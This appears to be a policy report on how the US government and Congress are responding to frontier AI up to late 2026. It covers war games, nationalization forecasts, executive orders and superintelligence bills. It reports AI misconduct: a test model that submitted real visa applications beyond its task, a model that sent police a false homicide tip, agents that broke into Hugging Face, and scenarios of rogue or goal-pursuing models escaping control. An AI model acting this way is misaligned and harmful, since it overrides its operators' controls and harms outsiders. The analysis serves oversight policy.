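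Ideology and legal doubts can therefore give way within weeks, under presidents of either party. But AIG's board accepted the terms because the company was about to go bankrupt, and Wilson was using a wartime power that Congress had already given him. A frontier developer with plenty of money could challenge the government in court, as the steel companies did successfully in 1952. Much of its value also lies in the skill of its researchers, who can resign. Even a frightened Congress, which can change the law in a few days, cannot easily make them do good research for an employer they dislike.

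How much this matters depends on what officials fear. If they fear that China will get AGI first, they need the researchers to keep working, and generous contracts are less likely than a seizure to drive them away. If they fear losing control of the AI, they may want the research to stop, and resignations would matter little to them. The government would not need to own the company in that case either, because Congress could order a halt without changing who owns it. Fear therefore makes strong government control much more likely, but raises the chance of public ownership less.

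### How players responded in war games

RAND, a nonprofit research organization that has long worked for the US government, runs a series of "Day After" AGI exercises. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year or so, and participants spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours on them. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. Each run lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players. They usually play the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, learn of a new development, and discuss the crisis again.

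*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a company announcing AGI. Players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support. In six runs, players often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and they considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a framework for working with the companies. But first they had to decide whether to believe the company, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself.

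The players' beliefs about AI strongly influenced their advice. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. This supports the view that alarmed officials will not let procedure stop them. However, Predd and colleagues do not list taking over the company among the main recommendations, even though it had just announced AGI and asked for help.

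*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, which is about loss of control. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

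Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In the first turn they could not settle on a response, because an attack by China might call for military preparations against it, while an attack by a rogue AI would require China's help. Once they knew the cause, players in every run wanted to shut down infected machines, attack the AI and cooperate with other countries, including China. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating a data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wanted quick access to AI companies' expertise, which some thought the government could get through a partnership. At least some players in every run also wanted AI research to continue, because they expected to need AI for defense.

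A third set of ten exercises, with 119 participants, dealt with an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). In Europe, RAND and its partners ran a cyberattack scenario with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Officials were reluctant to act against the fictional company responsible because their government had publicly backed and funded it, and they had to rely on the company's own account of the danger (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

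*Intelligence Rising*, a game that researchers in Britain began developing in 2018, covers years of competition rather than a single crisis. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team can take up to two policy actions it invents and decide what AI research to fund, openly or in secret. A facilitator decides the results. If a team reaches the most advanced level of AI, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

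In most games, governments competed through companies by giving them money, contracts or other support. In what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "a large minority of games", the United States and China competed directly, which often required nationalization. But their definition of nationalization includes public-private partnerships, so this finding is consistent with both a full takeover and soft nationalization. The United States could arrange partnerships more easily, while China could more easily nationalize companies fully. Governments usually reacted late, and hurried negotiations near the end of a game seldom produced a satisfactory agreement.

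*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and Lifland with three co-authors, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. It does not report how often players made each choice. In the scenario, China steals an advanced model from the leading American company, OpenBrain, and the White House responds by putting military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. In October 2027 an employee leaks evidence that a newer model is pursuing its own aims. Government officials then join OpenBrain's leaders on a committee that oversees the company. The officials consider replacing the chief executive but back down when employees protest.

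The story has two endings. In one, the committee lets work on the model continue, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain shuts the model down, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer computing power to the company from its American rivals. OpenBrain stays formally private in both. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the story's timing is close to their single most likely date for AGI, although their median date was somewhat later. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, published another version with three leading companies, because no single company dominated the real industry as OpenBrain does in the story.

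| Exercise | Runs | Players | Was party modelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, Two Moonshots | 6 | Usually 10–16 per run | No |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in total | No |
| RAND, AI-designed virus | 10 | 119 in total | No |
| RAND, Europe | 3 | 15–20 senior officials per run | Not reported |
| *Intelligence Rising* | 43 | Usually 8–12 per game | Partly, through elections and the president's party |
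| *AI 2027* exercises | About 25 | No published total | Not reported; the scenario leaves the president's party unnamed |

### What the games can show

Girven says RAND's exercises are meant for preparedness rather than prediction. They are good at revealing what officials would need but don't have. For example, players in different rooms repeatedly asked for a way to check companies' claims, which is useful to know even if the crisis never happens.

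War games are much weaker evidence about how likely a takeover is. A two-hour meeting has no courts, lobbyists, markets or angry voters, which are the main obstacles to nationalization. Players who recommend drastic measures don't have to defend them afterward. The designers also choose the crisis, so a scenario in which a company asks for help will naturally produce more ideas for helping it than for seizing it.

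*Intelligence Rising* has similar problems. Its designers built it so that companies would get ahead of governments that did not plan for new AI, so late government action in the game is partly a result of the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the recollections of three facilitators who had helped design the game and who differed in how they handled an attempt to nationalize a company. The facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The players mostly came from universities, think tanks, training courses and AI companies, and all five conference games took place at events for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

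In the game, American decisions about AI often followed party lines and could change abruptly after an election, and a shift of the presidency to the right could set AI policy back. These findings are hard to trust because the players were acting out what they believed about Democrats and Republicans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players had trouble switching between presidents of different parties. RAND's players represented their department's interests but did not have to imitate any real officeholder, so their choices cannot show whether a Trump cabinet would differ from a Democratic one.

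A better test would give the same crisis to teams of former officials from each party. Recruiting them is possible. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* describes five exercises about an authoritarian president, organized by Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice. The 175 participants included Republicans, Democrats and independents. Running enough games would be harder. If 30% of one party's teams and 60% of the other's would take over an AI company, researchers would need about 42 games for each party to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference at the usual 5% significance level. RAND has run enough exercises in total to make this feasible, but it did not divide the teams by party.

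### Would a single project be safer?

Government control of AGI development would remove one reason for carelessness, which is that competing companies may weaken their safety rules when a less cautious rival gets ahead. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether centralization is likely or desirable, but it points out that a single project could set one threshold for pausing and apply it to everyone. Such a project could also protect its models better against foreign spies. However, the paper warns that a careless or insecure project might harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

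It therefore proposes that any member of the technical staff be able to stop a training run immediately. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The manager who carries out stop requests would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A board of technical experts would vote before training began, after its first phase, before staff used the model internally, and before the model got access to more systems. Each approval would require more than a simple majority. The project's engineers would have to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risks were acceptably low.

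Urgent warnings would go to the president through a channel like the one intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

Nobody can yet produce a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, so the report concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. These pauses are the proposal's greatest difficulty, because the government would most likely start such a project to beat China, and its leaders would then have to obey a board that kept telling them to stop. In Two Moonshots, the players who worried most about China wanted to go faster. Congress could give the board legal authority, but it could also take that authority away once the project seemed to be falling behind.

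Centralization might also replace a race between companies with a more dangerous one between states. In quite a few games of *Intelligence Rising*, the losing side launched an attack to stop the leader. Secrecy is another problem, because journalists, courts and rival companies would find it much harder to spot mistakes in a secret AGI project. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until Roosevelt died. A government that owned an AGI project might also hesitate to admit a failure, as the European officials did over a company they had only funded.

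A single project would leave fewer places where an accident could start, but each bad decision would have greater consequences. The project would be safer only if its leaders could actually stop it.

### The forecasts and the record to December 2026

No state-led AGI project exists, and the government has not taken over a frontier developer. The nearest thing to a new Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the wartime effort. It uses the Energy Department's computers and data to speed up scientific research with AI, in partnership with private companies. Aschenbrenner's deadline of 2027 or 2028 has not passed, so his main prediction could still come true. The mood in Washington changed in September 2026, roughly when he had expected.

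The forecast of soft nationalization has matched events best so far. The US government restricted foreigners' access to models, influenced who got early access to new ones and punished a supplier, all without buying an AI developer. It usually cited national security. As the forecast also predicted, the government has not ordered American companies to stop training more capable models.

But in the forecast, the government combines measures to suit each danger and gradually tightens its control. In practice, agencies used whatever powers they had, sometimes for opposite purposes. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on Claude, while the Commerce Department suspended Fable because it considered the model's safeguards too weak. The government also loosened control at times, as when the Commerce Department lifted that suspension after 18 days.

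The forecast that government control would come before superintelligence has some early support. Officials put informal pressure on developers well before Congress passed any law on frontier AI, much as the forecast described. However, the government still depends on companies for information. RAND's players had worried about how to establish who was responsible for an attack. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the answer came from OpenAI, which was willing to investigate itself and traced the attack to its own agents.

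The industry is also still private, as in Bostrom's model, and OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. But Bostrom wanted governments to assure companies and foreign investors that they would be secure. Instead, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and the Commerce Department's order over Fable shut out even the company's foreign employees. Both actions are likely to make foreign investors more cautious.

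None of these forecasts depends mainly on which party is in power. The strongest federal interventions so far came from a Republican administration that had promised to leave the industry alone, which suggests that security worries can override a party's usual preferences. It is harder to say whether a Democratic administration would have used the same powers, because none has yet governed with models this capable.

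## Two presidents: Biden's and Trump's policies compared

Joe Biden required AI developers to report on their largest models, and Donald Trump cancelled the requirement on his first day back in office. By October 2026 Trump's own officials were considering compulsory reporting again. Between those dates, AI models had become able to work for hours without help, and some had broken into other companies' computers. A fair comparison has to separate each president's beliefs from the circumstances he faced.

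| | Biden, 2021–2025 | Trump, since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by developers | Made it compulsory for the largest models | Ended the duty; since October 2026 has demanded immediate notice of incidents, without a rule to enforce it |
| Government testing | By agreement, with two companies | By agreement, with five companies; since June 2026 has asked for up to 30 days' access before release |
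| Export controls | Limited sales of advanced chips to China; issued a worldwide licensing rule in his last week | Dropped the worldwide rule; allowed some chip sales to China; suspended two American models for 18 days; limited remote access to chips |
| Federal use of AI | Encouraged it, with safeguards for risky uses | Encourages it, with similar safeguards and a ban on ideological bias |
| View of catastrophic risk | Treated it as a real possibility | Called it a hoax, while his officials prepare for parts of it |

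### Biden's reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it covered how federal agencies should use AI or study its effects, but section 4.2 directed the commerce secretary to collect information from AI companies under the Defense Production Act. This requirement applies to developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security (Federal Register, 2023). Examples in the order include models that automate cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or help non-experts make biological weapons.

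Developers had to report their plans for training such a model, who held its weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But the order set no standard for models to meet and gave officials no power to stop a release.

Until the commerce secretary wrote a new definition, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 calculations per second. At that speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Training runs rarely get much more than 40% of the theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about a fifth of the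 threshold, so the duty was a precaution against the next generation of models.

The Commerce Department began demanding information in early 2024. In September it proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized it when Biden left office, so the duty to report still rested on the executive order alone.

### Repeal, the action plan and the legislative framework

Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Three days later Trump signed his own order, which gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and required them to review what agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

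In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That is hard to believe, because American developers kept releasing better models during the fifteen months Biden's order was in force. A better argument for the repeal is that compulsory reporting might have led to licensing.

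The action plan, *Winning the Race*, came out in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy with notes, classifies it as applying mainly to the government rather than to companies. The plan recommended cutting regulations, building data centers faster and selling American AI abroad. But its passages on safety resembled Biden's policies. They warned that the most powerful models might soon create new dangers from cyberattacks and from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They also directed the Commerce Department's testing office to evaluate models for these dangers, and called for research on how models work and how to control them.

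In March 2026 Trump published a framework for the legislation he wanted from Congress. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists its subjects as protecting children, strengthening communities, supporting creators, defending free speech, enabling innovation and preparing workers. The list does not include catastrophic risk, which alarmed Congress six months later.

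### Where the two administrations agreed

Government testing of AI models has been voluntary for developers under both presidents. Biden set up the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but kept the testing and later extended it to three more companies.

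In his executive order of June 2026, Trump asked for more access than Biden's officials had obtained. He had postponed signing it in May, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The draft he rejected provided for 90 days of access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He settled on 30 days. The order also encourages developers to give early access to some operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

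Both presidents also relied on promises from AI companies. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised Biden that they would test their models before release, protect the weights and share information about risks. Three years later, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* still counted such commitments among the existing building blocks of a safety system. Trump's accord of September 2026 was the second White House pledge of this kind.

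Export policy has differed more. Trump has been more willing than Biden to trade with China, but also more willing to use export controls against an American developer. Biden restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules several times. A week before he left office, his administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world, and to export the weights of some powerful models. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Trump's policy on China has changed repeatedly. His administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision that summer. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there in return for a share of the revenue. His administration also used export controls to suspend Claude Fable 5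 and Mythos 5, and in November 2026 it limited Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

Much of Biden's policy on AI inside the federal government survived under new names. Trump ordered the White House to rewrite Biden's two main memoranda on federal AI within 60 days, Government Technology reported. The replacements, issued in April 2025, kept a chief AI officer in each large agency and still required extra checks where AI could seriously affect people's rights or safety. The clearest partisan change came that July, when Trump barred agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

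Both presidents wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. Biden issued a national security memorandum on the subject in October 2024. The news site Leodex reported in *Trump signs executive order to accelerate AI in military and intelligence* that Trump replaced it in June 2026. A month earlier, his administration had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks.

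### From rejecting guardrails to signing the accord

When members of Congress and the heads of the AI companies called for restraint in September 2026, Trump at first refused. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Axios reported on 14 September. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the six companies.

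The accord is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its terms, which commit each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They are also meant to keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
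3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them again from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

American companies listed on the stock market already check their accounts in much this way, but Congress made those checks compulsory in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It also created a body to inspect the auditors and set prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. The AI accord has no legal requirement, inspection body or criminal penalties, and says only that codifying the steps in law may make sense "over time".

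Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Vice President JD Vance likewise praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord is still a concession of a sort, because Trump had just dismissed the danger when he signed a document about stopping models from hacking systems against their makers' wishes.

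### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the accord, Trump also said he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

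Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. In Trump's first term he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Hindustan Times reports that the three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants.

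The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report to Trump (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so the report is due around 12 February 2027. It must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation might do. Under the charter, the Force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards.

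The Force's first case came before it had a charter. In early October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one and submitted it instead. The department processed none of the applications. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

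At its October meeting the Force put Michael in charge of designing a reporting system and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. Stan notes that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton went further in a television interview two days later. According to MeriTalk (2026), he said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and used the visa case to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. He also rejected the idea that a developer could escape blame because its AI had acted by itself. But he said the government should stay informed without holding developers back.

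Although Trump mocks the fear of a large-scale loss of control over AI, the government under him has adopted an official definition of a small one. It appears in voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing, which three federal agencies published on 16 October. The guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. The definition includes incidents that harm nobody outside the company, but excludes those in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. Companies can also report near-misses, and the guidance advises them to keep records that nobody can secretly alter and to find the cause of an incident before restarting a system.

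The guidance would not have helped much in another case Anthropic disclosed. In July, one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company did not detect this until late September and told the police in early October. A duty to report immediately would have shortened the delay by perhaps a week or two, because most of it came before the company knew. Shortening the rest would require a duty to monitor models, but the accord contains only a promise to monitor them.

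Since then the administration has mostly filled in details. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department started its own task force of that name on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters. On 3 December officials and the accord's signatories agreed on deadlines. Besides hiring auditors, the companies must announce by the end of December how they will introduce their internal controls, and have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Participants at the meeting also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about encryption pose no immediate, widespread threat (CNA).

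None of this has produced a compulsory rule yet. In late November, federal policy on frontier AI was still largely voluntary, according to Tam's *United States*. If Trump wants compulsory reporting before Congress acts, his lawyers could try relying on the clause of the Defense Production Act that Biden used.

### The administration's reasons and the replies

Competition with China is the administration's main argument for light rules. An American law would not bind a laboratory in Beijing. If it slowed American developers enough for China to get ahead, the most dangerous models would belong to a government that Washington cannot inspect or sue, and the United States would have less power to deal with the danger. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, although Washington and Beijing agreed in September to hold talks on AI. Kupor told Axios that nobody disagrees with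 the president that "we need to win" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

The argument is strong against a long pause but weak against reporting and testing, which take little of a developer's time. The suspension of Fable 5 almost certainly cost Anthropic more than the reports Biden required. Democrats have also questioned whether Trump follows his own reasoning. In August 2025 six Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, urged him to reconsider letting Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. If keeping the lead over China justifies weaker safety rules, it is hard to see why the United States should sell China chips that help it catch up.

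Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to write regulations as if knowledge were fixed, because they would soon be obsolete and have unintended effects. Biden's threshold, for example, counted the calculations used in training, but developers have since learned to make models more capable by letting them compute for longer when they answer. A model below the threshold could therefore be more dangerous than one above it.

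A rule can be written so that officials can update it. Biden's order required the commerce secretary to keep the threshold up to date, and the June 2026 order uses a test of hacking ability that officials can revise. Waiting also has a downside. If the reporting duty had survived, the government would have had a legal right to developers' red-team results as their models became good at hacking, though nobody can say whether those results would have predicted the attack on Hugging Face.

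Kupor and other officials also believe that audits and reports to boards create serious legal risks for companies under securities law. A director who ignores an auditor's written warning gives shareholders a reason to sue. This incentive is real and will apply to more developers as they go public. But securities law mainly protects investors from being misled, so a company that tells them its model might cause a catastrophe, and then trains it anyway, may have met its obligations to them.

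In September, replying to Dario Amodei's essay, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, since they were setting the pace. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes his reasons. He argued that a company that thinks its unreleased model is too dangerous can already stop. It also has a selfish reason to be careful, he said, because it could face enormous claims if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. He wrote that demanding regulation first would look like blackmail or an attempt to write rules that keep competitors out.

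Events have partly supported him. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced model for a little over two weeks that summer, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* notes. Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before improving its safeguards. Even Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, who was not calling for a slowdown, said alignment might eventually limit how fast his company scaled up.

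But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors and, before long, loses customers and staff. If the leading companies agree to slow down together, they may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei asked for a waiver. Lawsuits are also a poor deterrent against the worst outcomes, since no developer could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their own pauses while calling again for tighter rules, according to Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. Sacks could answer that the companies still want rules that suit them, but they had already paused, so they were no longer making regulation a condition of pausing.

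Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has drafted an AI bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, raised a different objection, telling CNN that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, asked whether it would produce real protections or was a public relations exercise. The dates set on 3 December partly answer Gottheimer's question. Trahan's objection is harder to answer, because a president can quickly undo a policy that has no statute behind it, as Trump did in January 2025 when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

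### Party, person or year

AI hardly changed between 13 January 2025, when Biden's administration issued its worldwide export rule, and 20 January, when Trump cancelled the reporting duty in Biden's order, so the difference in policy must have come from the party or the person. Party is the better explanation, since the Republican platform had promised the repeal. Trump strongly influenced that platform, but other Republicans also opposed Biden's order, and most other Republican presidents would probably have cancelled it too.

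Later policy changes had more to do with timing than with the president's party or character. Both presidents wanted more oversight once AI had become more capable, although they started from different positions. In 2022, the Biden administration's main statement on AI was a non-binding document concerned largely with discrimination and privacy. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, Biden made reporting compulsory. Between January 2025 and October 2026, Trump's administration went from removing oversight to seeking early access to models, suspending two of them and discussing mandatory reports, even though his party and character had not changed.

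Trump's personal influence is clearest where Republicans disagree. Curi reports that inside the administration, Bessent and Wiles have worked for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that regulation will slow development or reduce competition. Trump has sided with each camp at different times. In Congress, Republican senators such as Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have led efforts to act on AI. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the issue is much less partisan there than Trump's opposition to binding rules would suggest. A different Republican president might well have accepted a bill that Trump would veto.

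A Democratic president in 2026 would not necessarily have been strict. Biden legally required frontier developers only to provide information, and his officials also preferred voluntary tests. A Democrat facing the summer's cyberattacks would probably have kept the reporting duty and might have extended it to incidents. Whether a Democrat would have imposed licences or a pause will remain a guess for some time, because each party has had only one president since ChatGPT appeared. The Force's report in February will be a better test of Trump's policy. If it recommends compulsory reporting and he agrees, the largest formal difference between his policy and Biden's will have lasted about two years.

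## Democrats and Republicans in Congress

The two parties' 2024 platforms say little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Republican platform, which has two sentences on AI, promises to repeal Biden's executive order and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The Democratic platform defends Biden's policy of promoting AI while managing its risks. Neither proposes a pause, a licensing system or a ban on superintelligence.

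Some politicians in both parties have since gone much further. Greg Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing House Democrats. In September 2026 he proposed prison sentences for people who build superintelligence. The same month Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said Dario Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development" (Basu 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who, according to MeriTalk, wants an independent AI agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration.

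Neither party has agreed on a position to replace its platform, so members' own proposals are a better guide to what Congress might do.

| Proposal | Who is behind it | What it covers | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pause: models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ban: models with superhuman or dangerous abilities | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies | Introduced September 2026; in committee |
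| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | No release without government testing; daily fines | Introduced September 2025 |
| Senate bill on catastrophic risk | Ted Cruz and John Thune (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Catastrophic risks; details not settled | Commerce secretary could ask for proof of precautions | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
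| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | Very large models from the biggest developers | A court order to halt a model | Private draft |
| Select committee on AI | John Hickenlooper and Ruben Gallego (Democrats) | AI policy as a whole | Subpoenas | Senate leaders have not committed to it |

Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress convenes on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

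### A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He had previously focused on the industry's growth and ownership. In March 2026 he introduced *S. 4214*, a bill to stop data center construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. He also proposed 50% public ownership of American AI companies and a $1,000 dividend for every American, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

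He and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The pause would be temporary and depend on how much computing power a developer uses, while the ban would be permanent and depend on what a model can do.

The pause would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. This is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice the pause's limit in 2023, so the pause would probably stop every frontier developer from training its next main model. A computing cluster just big enough to fall under Biden's reporting requirement could reach 10^25 operations in about three days, running at 40% of its theoretical speed.

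The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a model review process. Developers would then submit plans before they began work on an advanced model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause could be long, although the bill's supporters call it temporary, because Congress would have to fund the department, the Senate would have to confirm its secretary, and ordinary rule-making is slow. A president who disliked the rules could also prolong the pause by leaving the department without staff, though Trump would have a motive to end it sooner.

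The sponsors changed their description of what the ban would cover. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what most people mean by AGI, so this version would have outlawed OpenAI's stated goal. The 23 September announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains. Under the new wording, a developer could build AGI with the department's approval, but would have to stop before the system became better than people. That point would be hard to identify, because AI models are usually much better at some tasks than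 others.

Both versions also ban any AI that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it performs on other tasks. The bill prohibits models with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify their own functions.

This list has caused the most obvious difficulty. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that AI already in use has the prohibited traits by the sponsors' own account. The sponsors said in September that existing models could create new viruses and automate research on better AI. Casar replied to such worries that the bill would not pause all AI, and the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities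 before it resorted to destroying a model. But no developer knows how to guarantee that a model cannot deceive people, so if the department applied this part of the bill strictly, it might have to ban ordinary chatbots.

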